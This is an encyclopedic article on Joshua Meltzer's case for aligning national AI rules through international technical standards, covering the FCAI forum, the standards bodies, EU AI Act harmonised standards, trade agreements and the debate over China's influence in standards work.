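# Joshua Meltzer on international AI standards and the bodies that write them

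## Meltzer, the Forum for Cooperation on AI and the standards bodies

Joshua Meltzer is a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, where he works on digital trade and artificial intelligence (AI). He argues that international technical standards can help align different countries' AI rules, provided that the organizations writing them stay focused on technical questions and open to participants from many countries. A technical standard is a document that specifies terms, tests, processes or product features. Most standards are voluntary, though a law or contract can make one binding.

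Meltzer has made this case mostly in joint papers, chiefly with Cameron Kerry, a Brookings colleague and former general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce. As a result, it is rarely clear who came up with which idea. Kerry alone wrote the fullest paper on standards from their joint project.

### Standards as a trade question

Meltzer came to AI from trade, having been a trade negotiator in Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade and then a diplomat at the Australian embassy in Washington before he joined Brookings. He has since taught digital trade law in Melbourne and Toronto and testified before the US Congress and the European Parliament. Someone with that training sees a national rule partly as a cost to exporters. If two countries require different tests of the same product, its maker pays for both, and a small firm may decide not to sell in the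 second country. A common international standard lowers the cost without obliging either country to copy the other's law, because both laws can refer to the same test. Governments had already accepted this reasoning for goods in the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, apply this reasoning to software. They imagine a company building a product from Canadian software for handling language, Japanese software for interpreting video and a French tool for analyzing networks. If national rules diverge, developers may have to build variants of a model or collect and store data differently for each market, and the expense is hardest on smaller firms. Kerry and Meltzer accept that countries legitimately differ in legal tradition, economic structure and priorities, so they think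 complete alignment is unlikely and do not ask for identical laws.

The trade view fits some AI standards better than others. Few people will object to a shared vocabulary or a common way of measuring error, but a standard on bias involves a judgment about fairness, and societies differ on fairness for reasons that have little to do with export costs. Kerry and colleagues concede in the 2021 report that standards-making "has never been entirely technical", so the condition in Meltzer's claim is a matter of degree.

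Meltzer's Critical Technology Standards Metric compares the capacity of seven countries (Australia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam) to help write and use standards for technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The metric was the subject of *Opportunities and challenges of critical technology standards in the Asia Pacific* (2022), an online Brookings event that he moderated.

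### The forum and its papers

Much of the work on AI standards comes out of the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Meltzer leads with Kerry. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, founded it in 2019 as an exchange among Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Japan and Singapore joined later. In 2021 the seven produced almost half of the world's GDP. According to Brookings' *The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, the forum aims to find opportunities for cooperation on AI regulation, standards, and research and development. Neither China nor any poor country is a member, although some sessions have dealt with AI policy in Africa and Latin America.

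The forum holds closed dialogues, at first all online, between senior officials of the seven governments and people from companies, universities and civil society. Meltzer calls it a "track-1.5" dialogue, a diplomats' term for talks that mix officials with outsiders. Under the Chatham House rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, so officials can think aloud without committing their governments. It also means that outside readers cannot tell which points in an FCAI paper came from officials and which from companies. The papers also draw on interviews and the writers' own research, and their recommendations do not bind the participating governments.

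Standards have come up often, but the only recent session mainly about them was the nineteenth dialogue, in June 2023 (Brookings dates it to the 27th, Kerry to the 22nd). Participants discussed Brazil's draft AI bill and cooperation on AI standards in the Indo-Pacific and across the Atlantic, and heard multinational perspectives on standard-setting. None of the ten dialogues between then and 31 March 2026 has "standards" in its title. The latest three dealt with AI adoption, the energy demands of data centers, and the uneven spread of AI's economic gains.

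Five texts matter most for Meltzer's argument. Kerry and Meltzer wrote the 2021 progress report with Andrea Renda, Alex Engler and Rosanna Fanni. Four of its fifteen recommendations are about standards:

- Develop AI standards step by step, as the technology matures.
- Encourage Chinese participation on terms that keep the work industry-led and research-driven.
- Extend trade rules on standards from goods to services.
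- Pay for more academics and companies to take part, and for meetings in more countries.

In 2022 Meltzer and Aaron Tielemans, who had helped with research for the 2021 report, published a policy brief on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Meltzer alone wrote *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (2023), which proposed new commitments on AI standards in trade agreements. Kerry then described the standards system at length in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024) and examined what the American, European and Chinese governments want from it. He thanks Meltzer among other colleagues and credits a table on the standards bodies to Meltzer's 2022 metric, but the conclusions are Kerry's own.

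The fifth text, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, is an essay by Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, dated 10 February 2025. It defends a decentralized system of AI governance that includes standards, and appears to be Meltzer's latest published statement on them. In a 2025 report on AI and trade, the WTO thanks him and more than two dozen other outsiders for comments on an early draft, but this is not evidence of his views.

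### How a standard gets made, and who decides

A standards development organization (SDO) writes and publishes technical standards. The work usually starts when experts see a need. A working group drafts a text, others review it and comment, a committee approves it, and the organization publishes it and revises it as the technology changes. Companies and their engineers do most of the drafting, along with some researchers, nonprofit groups and officials. SDOs generally aim for consensus. Kerry considers the final test of a standard's quality to be whether companies choose to use it.

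The rules on who decides vary between standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national bodies, and each country has one vote, so a company that wants a certain clause must persuade its national body. In the IEC, one national committee per country appoints the experts and delegates. In ISO, full members vote, while "correspondent" members attend as observers. The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, has one vote, as does each EU member state that takes part. Kerry notes that representatives of EU states also hold a majority of the secretariat positions in ISO and IEC and their committees.

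In 2021, Kerry and colleagues credited the voting rule with keeping any one country, including China, from dominating, though they called their evidence anecdotal. Much of a standard's text also takes shape before the vote, in working groups, and depends on who can afford to attend.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose members are individuals. Its standards arm runs some projects for individuals and others for representatives of companies, government agencies and universities. Engineers don't have to go through a national delegation to work on a draft, so a country with many interested engineers can have many participants. The IEEE published one of the first sets of AI ethics principles in 2015 and has since developed about 20 standards on AI and machine learning. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations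 agency, also writes standards, through study groups open to companies and universities.

The central body for AI is SC 42 (formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a joint subcommittee that ISO and IEC set up in 2018. One of its standards, ISO/IEC 22989, defines concepts and terms. Two others, 23894 and 42001, cover managing AI risks. In 2021, Kerry and colleagues wanted agreement on vocabulary first. Standards for how AI systems should work and how companies should govern them were to follow only once there was enough practical experience.

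By January 2025, SC 42 had published 21 standards and was developing eight more, according to a British database that Kerry and colleagues consulted. The same database listed about 254 AI-specific standards from all bodies, finished or in progress. SC 42 had members from 59 countries. In March 2024, Kerry had counted 17 standards and reports issued and 27 in development. A drop from 27 to eight in development, with only four more published, suggests that the two counts follow different rules. The totals will have changed since January 2025, but these counts don't give a reliable rate of growth.

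Newcomers easily confuse three further bodies, each of which has a different job.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private nonprofit and the national standards body of the United States. It represents the country in ISO and IEC, accredits American standards development organizations, and approves American national standards. The specialized organizations it accredits, including the IEEE, draft the standards.

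The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency within the Department of Commerce. It does measurement research, coordinates federal agencies' participation in standards work, and publishes voluntary guidance such as its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Despite its name, it is not an SDO. NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, distinguish two kinds of standards in their *Report on NIST Leadership for the Implementation of the U.S. Standards Strategy* (2024): measurement standards, which a government laboratory may produce alone, and documentary standards, which participants in voluntary organizations draft by consensus. Meltzer was one of seven visiting experts who gave written observations for the report. The committee warned that NIST's guidance sometimes overlaps with an SDO's standard. Experts then divide their time between the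 two, and companies may have to follow both if the government uses its buying power to promote the NIST version. The committee expected small firms to suffer most.

American agencies can also make a voluntary standard compulsory by writing it into their rules, as the Energy Department did in 2023 with an ISO standard on testing commercial and industrial pumps. Federal policy requires agencies to use standards from outside government unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

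CEN-CENELEC is a pair of European standards organizations that work together. The European Commission can ask them for a harmonised standard, which supports a particular EU law and overrides the national standards of member states. Kerry says only 20% of standards in the EU start with these requests, and the rest start with industry proposals. CEN-CENELEC often adopts an ISO/IEC text, sometimes with changes. It is now writing standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act, and a company that meets them will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A CEN-CENELEC standard can therefore have legal weight in Europe from the start, whereas an SC 42 standard has none until a government adopts it or it is written into a contract.

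### Standards in a network of institutions

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and three founders of OpenAI called for an international AI body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerry and colleagues replied in the 2025 essay that consolidation would be premature. They argue that AI changes too fast and unpredictably for any one institution to have the knowledge it would need, and that rivalry between the United States and China leaves little room for deep agreement at the UN. They prefer many overlapping forums. If one stalls, others can carry on, and governments can compare the results of several experiments. Their model is the internet, which runs on common protocols without a central governing body. They admit that the internet also spread harmful material, and that engineers had to add security and privacy protections later.

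Kerry and colleagues think standards work is perhaps the most advanced part of this network, because a standard can turn a broad principle into a procedure that companies under different legal systems can follow. They point out that SC 42 has members from more countries than the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies whose AI principles many governments have endorsed. They add that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members did not adopt a proposal for a new UN body to coordinate standards and instead called on the existing organizations to collaborate. Kerry and colleagues still want wider access for governments, industry and civil society, especially in low- and middle-income countries, so that the standards also suit places that don't build AI.

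The case for redundancy is weaker for standards than for other parts of the network. Two safety institutes can study the same risk and learn from each other's mistakes, but rival standards for the same task split the market, creating a barrier that trade negotiators want to remove. In 2023 Meltzer wrote that the spread of forums was potentially "a feature rather than a bug", but he also saw drawbacks, including duplicated effort, the exclusion of some governments and the failure to carry progress from one forum to another. The 2025 essay treats duplication mostly as a benefit. In standards work, duplication is a benefit only if the bodies end up adopting each other's texts, as CEN-CENELEC often does with those of ISO and IEC.

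At FCAI's twentieth dialogue, on 17 October 2023, the organizers asked participants which of six international channels most needed cooperation on AI. Kerry reports that more than 40% put AI standards first, a figure that recurs in arguments for giving standards priority. An even split would have given each channel about 17%, so participants at that meeting clearly favored standards.

The poll was still taken at only one meeting. The forum invites officials of seven rich governments and experts who already follow AI policy, and it had held its session on standards less than four months earlier. The poll could not capture the priorities of Beijing or of most developing countries. Because of the forum's confidentiality, readers cannot compare how officials and company staff voted. Participants also voted on where cooperation is needed, so the result is not evidence that standards succeed in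 aligning national rules. Others can repeat the result without mentioning these limits. In summarizing a keynote by Kerry, the ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes standards as the "number one priority for global AI collaboration" but does not identify who ranked them.

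## How standards could align national AI rules

Two governments may write different AI laws with roughly the same aims, such as making systems accurate and having their makers consider who could be harmed. If engineers in both countries agree on what "accuracy" means and how to measure it, a test result from one country means the same thing in the other. If they also agree on how a company should look for risks and keep records, the company can use one set of records to answer most of both regulators' questions. Each government can then accept use of the standard as evidence of compliance with its own law, and trade rules can put pressure on governments to choose international standards over national ones. A third country can join later by accepting the same evidence.

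Each step depends on the one before it. A regulator can't accept a test that nobody has defined, and a trade rule that refers to international standards has no effect if none exist.

### Why the 2021 report wanted to go slowly

In 2021, Kerry and colleagues called for a "stepwise" approach in recommendation 11 of their report. It starts with vocabulary, then moves to cross-cutting standards, such as those on risk management, and then to standards for particular applications. International talks on a given standard could begin when the technology has matured somewhat or when a government has adopted rules that create a need for it.

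Their reason for waiting is a lack of evidence. To write a testable standard on explaining an AI system's decisions, drafters need data from working systems and cases where one method succeeded and another failed. Without that evidence, drafters are guessing, and companies pay to comply with the guess until someone revises the standard. Waiting also has a drawback. Kerry and colleagues note that a widely used product or open-source tool can become a de facto standard before any committee has met.

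The two triggers in recommendation 11 can also conflict. A legislature may adopt rules that create an urgent need for standards while the technology is still immature, as the EU did with the AI Act.

Recommendation 11 also proposed a database of national and international AI standards under development, to help governments coordinate. In 2025 the ITU and its partners launched the AI Standards Exchange Database, a shared catalogue with a similar purpose. The similarity is not evidence that the recommendation influenced them, because a catalogue is an obvious idea and the British database that Kerry and colleagues consulted in January 2025 already tracked standards from many bodies. For the coordination proposed in 2021, the most useful entries are unfinished drafts, because once two countries have published competing standards, a catalogue can only record the conflict.

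### Two legal links

Meltzer's argument relies on two legal rules that refer to standards, one that rewards companies and one that binds governments.

The first is the AI Act's presumption of conformity. A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the EU must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. It may choose how to show that it complies, but if it follows a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it does. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies limits this presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act that the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping creates no presumption about human oversight.

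A standard triggers the presumption only once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, not when CEN-CENELEC publishes it. The Commission told the EU's ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and cites it if satisfied. The presumption is not final, so an authority can still act if it finds that a system breaks the law.

In *The European Union AI Act*, a policy brief written while the EU was still negotiating the law, Meltzer and Tielemans (2022) expected the presumption of conformity to create demand for AI standards and a strong incentive to design products around them. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so they have the same incentive. Meltzer and Tielemans therefore wanted the EU to balance its "Euro-centric" way of making standards against the need for global ones. The presumption brings countries' rules closer only if the European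 text stays close to the international one. Otherwise, it encourages companies to follow a regional standard.

The TBT Agreement also ties national rules to international standards. Under Article 2.4, WTO members must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's legitimate aim. A government that departs from an international standard must justify doing so. It may still choose not to regulate, and "as a basis" allows it to adapt the standard. Meltzer points out that the agreement also helps identify which standards count as international, because the body that sets them must be open to at least all WTO members. CEN-CENELEC, whose members are European, does not qualify.

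### The services gap and Meltzer's remedies

The TBT Agreement covers only goods. Its duty to use international standards applies to rules on a hospital scanner with a diagnostic model built in, but not when the hospital sends its images to the same model over the internet, because the hospital is then buying a service. Companies sell much of their AI as a service, through cloud computing or software connections that let a customer's program call the model, so the trade rule central to the argument does not apply to a large part of the market.

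Recommendation 13 of the 2021 report would extend the duty to services. Kerry and colleagues suggested starting with agreements between two countries or a small group, and taking the rule to the WTO later. They also raised the idea of linking participation in standards work to compliance with WTO rules, mainly with China in mind. By 2023 Meltzer thought rivalry over AI would keep the WTO from making much progress. He instead worked out what could go into free trade agreements and into digital economy agreements, which cover matters such as data flows and online commerce.

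His central proposal is a TBT-style duty for AI services. Governments would base their AI rules on international standards but could adapt them to local conditions, and rules that followed a standard would be presumed consistent with the trade agreement. Meltzer recognized that the freedom to adapt standards might leave the duty with little effect. ISO/IEC 23894, for instance, covers how an organization manages its own AI risks, while the EU is concerned with a system's effects on people's fundamental rights, so the EU could reasonably decide that the standard was unfit for its purpose. Meltzer would therefore require governments to run an open standards process, invite comments and give reasons for their decisions. They could still depart from the international standard, but their trading partners could better judge whether they meant to protect the public or local companies.

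Meltzer's second remedy borrows from the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The agreement requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment and to restrict trade no more than their goals require, but each government chooses how much risk it will tolerate. If the same rule applied to AI, a government would have to name the harm it fears, assess it, and explain any restriction that goes beyond what its chosen level of protection needs. This is probably the best fit of Meltzer's proposals, because it lets governments hold different values but still requires them to give reasons. It is also demanding, because while scientists can often measure how much of a pesticide is harmful, no comparable measure exists for harm to dignity or political debate.

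Meltzer also wants mutual recognition of conformity assessments and audits. An approved body in the exporting country would test a product against the importing country's rules, and the importing country would accept the result. For audits, the two governments would need to agree on who qualifies as an auditor and what an audit report must contain. Meltzer and Tielemans wrote in 2022 that if EU member states differ in their capacity to apply the AI Act, other countries will find it harder to negotiate mutual recognition with them.

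Finally, trade agreements could refer to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an agreed tool for assessing risk. Meltzer favors it partly because it already refers to international standards. But a single country's agency wrote the framework and can revise it, so it would fail his own openness test for international standards. Other governments might reasonably prefer the ISO/IEC texts it refers to.

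### An illustrative example: hiring software

In this invented example, a company in Singapore provides software that ranks job applicants as an online service to employers in the EU, Japan and the United States. In each market, the company spends $40,000 on documentation, $60,000 on testing, $50,000 on an outside audit and $30,000 on legal work to adapt the product. The table shows its total costs across the three markets.

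| Cost | Three separate standards | One shared standard | Shared standard and mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | $120,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Testing | $180,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Outside audits | $150,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Local legal work | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | $540,000 | $340,000 | $240,000 |

The legal bill doesn't change, but the shared standard saves $200,000 because the company documents and tests its product once. Mutual recognition saves another $100,000 because one audit serves all three markets.

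The estimate of the second saving may be too high. Meltzer and Tielemans noted that the draft AI Act let makers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems, and the final law keeps that approach for hiring software. If the company needs no outside audit for Europe, mutual recognition saves it only $50,000. Mutual recognition would matter more for AI in medical devices and other products that need third-party assessment.

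Suppose the test shows that the software shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female ones. With a shared standard, regulators in all three markets get the same two figures, calculated the same way. They can still disagree about whether the gap is unlawful, whether an employer may justify it, who is liable, and what a rejected applicant has a right to know. The company may therefore have to change its product for one market, even though it ran only one test.

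### The European standards so far

The AI Act is the most important test of the argument so far, and its standards are late. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. Both organizations missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

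In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, European Union legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI because, they wrote, late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

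Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that CEN-CENELEC adopted one of the requested standards, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets out a quality management system for organizations that provide AI systems and mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have one. In October 2026 the other requested standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development. A company could therefore base its quality system on a cited standard, but had none for most of the Act's requirements on the AI system itself.

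Standards for general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots, are further behind. Meltzer's 2023 paper was mainly about such models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for them. The Commission directs developers to a code of practice, which cannot give them the presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 also departs from the international route. SC 42 had already produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that helps any organization that makes or uses AI to manage it according to the organization's own policies and goals. When CEN-CENELEC adopts an ISO/IEC text, it normally keeps the international number and adds "EN" in front. Here it produced a separate standard, with "for EU AI Act regulatory purposes" in the title, for providers that must satisfy that Act, whose goals include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

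Meltzer predicted this kind of mismatch in 2023, when he discussed the ISO/IEC standards on risk. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has probably done some of the work that EN 18286 requires, such as assigning responsibilities and keeping records, but its certificate does not give it the presumption of conformity. The Singapore company would still have to work out how the two standards differ. Later European standards may stay closer to the ISO/IEC texts on more technical subjects, which is likelier for logging than for risks to rights.

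The delays give some support to the caution in recommendation 11, because the EU set a legal timetable before the standards existed and the drafters could not meet it. But a government that waits for the technology to mature may leave people unprotected for years, and AI has changed so quickly that "mature" is hard to define. The delays are better evidence against fixing a date for the standards in advance than against regulating early.

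Meltzer's procedural remedy is also relevant in Europe. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November to ensure that AI standards are developed more openly. Without that openness, outsiders will struggle to tell why a European standard differs from an international one.

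### What trade agreements require

Trade agreements have done less than European law to connect AI rules to standards. When Meltzer surveyed them in 2023, the New Zealand–UK and Australia–Singapore agreements had gone furthest. Their governments committed to take part in AI standards work, share experience and discuss which standards they might need. The New Zealand–UK agreement also commits the parties to a risk-based approach to AI regulation. Meltzer called the standards commitments "limited" and treated a duty to base rules for AI services on international standards as still to be negotiated.

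Non-binding provisions may still be worth having. In *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, an October paper from the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), Sisto and van der Marel (2025) compared binding and non-binding provisions in preferential trade agreements. They found 537 "AI-related" provisions in 137 agreements, with 60% of the provisions binding. This broad category covers customs duties on digital transmissions, data protection, data flows, intellectual property, and a mixed group of newer issues that includes standards and mutual recognition. They drew the categories partly from Meltzer's earlier work on AI and trade.

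They then looked at trade between 2000 and 2020 in industries where European companies were relatively likely to use AI, from information technology to wood and paper products. Their model, a standard tool in trade research, separates the effect of an agreement from lasting ties between two countries, changes in each country's overall trade, and any steady trend in trade between the pair. They measured the "depth" of each agreement by how many of the relevant provisions it contained. Greater depth was associated with about 13.2% more trade for binding provisions and 11.8% more for non-binding ones. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, a weak threshold.

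The results for separate groups of provisions are more relevant to standards. In the group that includes standards, non-binding provisions were associated with more trade, while binding ones showed no clear effect. Cooperation may work well without legal force while governments are still learning about a technology, or there may have been too few binding provisions to detect an effect. The group also includes competition policy and data sharing, so the results cannot be attributed to standards alone, and the trade data end before most of the AI clauses Meltzer discusses could have had any effect. The study is a reason to take non-binding commitments seriously, but it does not test the duty he proposes.

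### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The main objection to aligning national AI rules through technical standards is that a standard cannot settle how much risk to people's rights a society should accept. Engineers can measure how often hiring software rejects women, but it is up to voters and courts to decide whether that rate is tolerable, and they may decide differently in Japan and France.

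Kerry and colleagues wrote in their 2021 report that cooperation "should not be interpreted as complete global harmonization". On this view, a standard provides a common test, and each country's law decides what result is acceptable. Meltzer's food-safety model works the same way, since each government would keep its own tolerance for risk.

The reply addresses much of the objection, but tests also involve value judgments. The standard in the example compared the shares of men and women who made the shortlist. It could instead have compared only men and women with similar qualifications, and the software might have passed one test and failed the other. A committee that chooses between these tests takes a position on fairness before any legislature sees the result.

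The presumption of conformity makes this harder to avoid. If a harmonised standard states which remaining risks are acceptable, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirement. The drafters then influence the pass mark as well as the test, although the Commission can refuse to cite their text or, in some circumstances, write its own specifications. A standard that dealt only with measurement would leave elected governments to decide which risks are acceptable. The company in Singapore could then run the same test for all three markets, but each market would set its own pass mark.

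## China's part in writing AI standards

A shared test saves companies less if China, one of the largest builders of AI, uses a different one. Chinese interest in SC 42 goes back almost to its founding, and the subcommittee met in Beijing in April 2018, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. In their 2021 report, Kerry and colleagues wanted China to keep taking part, but on terms that would keep the work technical.

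Meltzer and his co-authors called China's standards work state-led and saw it as a danger to trade. International standards open markets only if governments also keep their other WTO promises to lower trade barriers. The Chinese government could promote Chinese AI standards abroad to help its leading companies, while using subsidies, security controls and other barriers to keep foreign rivals out of China. Chinese firms would then benefit from common standards in other countries, and foreign firms would get little in return.

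### How China writes its standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government agency, runs China's standards system and represents the country in ISO and IEC. As Kerry explains in his 2024 paper, a law that took effect in 2018 makes standards compulsory if they affect matters such as health, safety and state security. Other standards are only recommended. A 2021 national strategy called for the government and the market to drive standards equally, and for 85% of national standards to align with international ones. It also put this work under the Communist Party's leadership.

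Zhu (2024), in *China's Approach to AI Standardisation*, found that private companies and research institutes had drafted China's national AI standards. Zhu calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led", so "state-led" alone is too simple a label. The government plans the work, supports the drafters, sets limits and publishes the result. For example, one national standard lists violations of "core socialist values" among the main security risks of generative AI. Its drafters took that item directly from government rules, so on such a subject it makes little difference whether a company or a ministry writes the text.

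Companies also do much of the international work. China has a national committee that mirrors SC 42. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia came to its December 2025 meeting, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, which follows Chinese standards work for Europe. At another meeting that SESEC describes, Huawei reported on SC 42, Alibaba on the body that writes internet protocols, and a government research academy on the ITU.

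### The 2021 findings and recommendation 12

Kerry and colleagues found no sign that ISO, IEC or IEEE had adopted AI standards designed around China. They credited the voting rule in ISO and IEC, as well as review by experts, who tend to reject proposals that serve a government's agenda but have little technical merit. A growing number of Chinese participants had more room to contribute in the IEEE, where individuals take part, but the emphasis on expertise had so far limited any single country's influence.

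They called this evidence anecdotal, and there was little record to check it against. In December 2020, ISO listed six published SC 42 standards and 22 in development, so the committee had not had many chances to adopt a bad one.

Recommendation 12 responds to a disagreement within the democracies over China's growing presence. Security officials were alarmed by it, while industry participants who worked alongside Chinese experts reported some useful contributions. Kerry and colleagues asked the forum's seven governments to form a joint view, with industry and others involved, and to encourage Chinese participation that follows the technical process. To discourage self-serving standards, the governments would also agree on penalties for anyone who strategically uses a standards body to slow or stall its work. The recommendation mentions "trade and other measures" but specifies no penalty,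 and it leaves open who would decide whether an objection amounts to stalling.

The 2021 report describes two possible futures, one in which countries share global AI standards and another in which standards split into a set centered on China and a set centered on the West. Kerry and colleagues thought the outcome depended partly on whether the international bodies produced usable standards. If those bodies failed, countries in the Digital Silk Road, China's program for exporting internet infrastructure, e-commerce and its own technology standards, would be especially likely to adopt Chinese ones. For this reason, Kerry and colleagues warned their own governments against slowing the bodies' work to frustrate China.

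### The case for alarm

Tews and Hogg (2025) argue in *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* that China has filled a space the United States left. In the article, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, they write that Western companies cut travel to standards meetings after 2008 and that Beijing later changed its laws to encourage participation. In 2021, Huawei sent more engineers to one meeting on internet protocols than Google and Apple combined. Tews and Hogg also say that Chinese officials vote as a bloc.

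Tews and Hogg's main example is New IP, a design for a new internet that Chinese engineers proposed at a UN telecommunications forum in 2019. They say it would have put the network under government control and made surveillance and censorship easier. China shelved it after Western governments objected. The episode is good evidence of what some Chinese participants wanted, but it shows that determined opposition can stop a proposal.

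Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe how China can gain influence without winning votes. They report that since 2017 the Digital Silk Road has brought 106 countries digital infrastructure worth over $22 billion, through Chinese companies' investments and contracts. A government that buys Chinese data centers and models, and takes advice from Chinese consultants, may copy Chinese rules because it is convenient.

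A Chinese standard for generative AI requires developers to sample 4,000 items from a source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information, a category that Wong and Fedasiuk say covers politically inconvenient material. If other countries copied the rule, Chinese models would already comply, but an American company would have to build a separate version, suppress some answers or give up those markets. China has also announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia.

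### The case that Washington misreads standards bodies

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023), in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*, point out that anyone who wants to impose a bad standard must first get a committee to approve it and then get companies to use it voluntarily. If a faction forces through a text that suits only its own members, the rest of the industry can usually ignore it.

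Sheehan and Feldgoise read 15 submissions that American private-sector organizations, mostly industry associations, had sent to NIST, to find out whether manipulation was common. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more mentioned the concern. Standards professionals told them much the same in private. They call their conclusion tentative, since organizations may have kept quiet for fear of a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. They also cite a newspaper report that Chinese participants in two telecommunications meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal, which plainly broke the rules.

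They found few documented cases of China using overseas projects to lock countries into its standards, and those mostly concerned railways. China's many agreements on mutual recognition of standards were largely ceremonial. These findings are the most direct answer to Wong and Fedasiuk, but they predate the wide use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Neither pair counts the countries that have adopted Chinese AI standards, so the size of this effect remains unknown.

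In *Standardizing the Future*, a 2021 report for the Atlantic Council, Neaher, Bray and colleagues counted the votes that nine countries held in 39 standards bodies. The United States had at least half the votes in 11 of them, and China had that share in none. For bodies with corporate members, they assigned each company to the country of its headquarters, which they admit is an imperfect guide to a government's influence. They partnered with the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American technology, and they recommend more government investment in that technology.

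They also describe SECAM, a French standard for color television. The French government promoted it for years, especially in former colonies, but most European countries chose a West German standard that was easier to edit, and even early adopters began to switch. Political pressure won SECAM some markets but did not make it the global norm. The parallel with the Digital Silk Road is imperfect, because China can offer cheap equipment and capable AI models along with its standards.

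Kerry's position lies between these two camps. Drawing on John Seaman, a researcher at a French institute, he describes a two-track Chinese strategy in which Chinese experts cooperate in ISO and similar bodies while the government signs bilateral agreements to recognize standards and links them to its overseas infrastructure program. Participants told Kerry that Chinese experts often contribute constructively and that committees reject most weak proposals. He is still concerned because the Chinese government has so much power over the participating companies, but he warns the United States and the EU against responding with more state control of their own.

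Kerry cites Sheehan and Feldgoise's Carnegie work to support what he heard. But both rely heavily on people who work in standards, who may be inclined to think well of the system.

### Does taking part bring control?

The two camps disagree mainly about whether more Chinese participation gives China more control over the standards that committees adopt and companies use. The available counts mostly measure participation.

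| Measure | Date | China | Comparison | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committees and subcommittees it takes part in | 2021 | 668, up from 465 in 2005 | Third, after the UK and Germany | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| ISO committee secretariats | 2021 | 69 | Sixth; Germany was first | Sheehan and Feldgoise |
| Secretariats of 11 joint ISO/IEC subcommittees on emerging technology | July 2021 | None | US: 45% | Neaher and colleagues |
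| Rapporteurs, who lead work on particular questions in the ITU's standards arm | July 2021 | 28% | US: 4% | Neaher and colleagues |
| Proposals to ISO and IEC on all subjects | 2025 | 505 | Not given | Wong and Fedasiuk, citing the Chinese government |

The 505 proposals are weak evidence of Chinese control. Many concerned AI and the internet, but the figure covers every subject and does not show how many proposals succeeded. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, Chinese companies receive a government subsidy for each proposal they submit, so they have a reason to submit poor ones. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge the debate over whether the number of proposals reflects real skill.

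The closest available count of China's results in SC 42 comes from its mirror committee. *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (SESEC, 2025) reports that by July 2025 the committee's international working group had led six published international standards and submitted two proposals. China had also adopted two SC 42 standards at home, on terminology and on management systems. These are the group's own figures, and they don't establish that all six standards came from SC 42. If they did, China would have led a sizable share of the subcommittee's output, which was 21 standards in January 2025.

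A Chinese expert may lead work on a standard without controlling it, for example by editing a text that suits everyone. Control would mean that a committee adopted a text favoring Chinese companies despite other members' reasonable objections, and that regulators or customers then used it. Neither Tews and Hogg nor Wong and Fedasiuk give an example of this from SC 42. ANSI, an American body, runs the committee's secretariat (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). But influence can be hard to see. Sheehan and Feldgoise note that whoever writes an early draft often has an outsized effect on the final standard, and the Chinese government gives its companies money and technical staff for that work.

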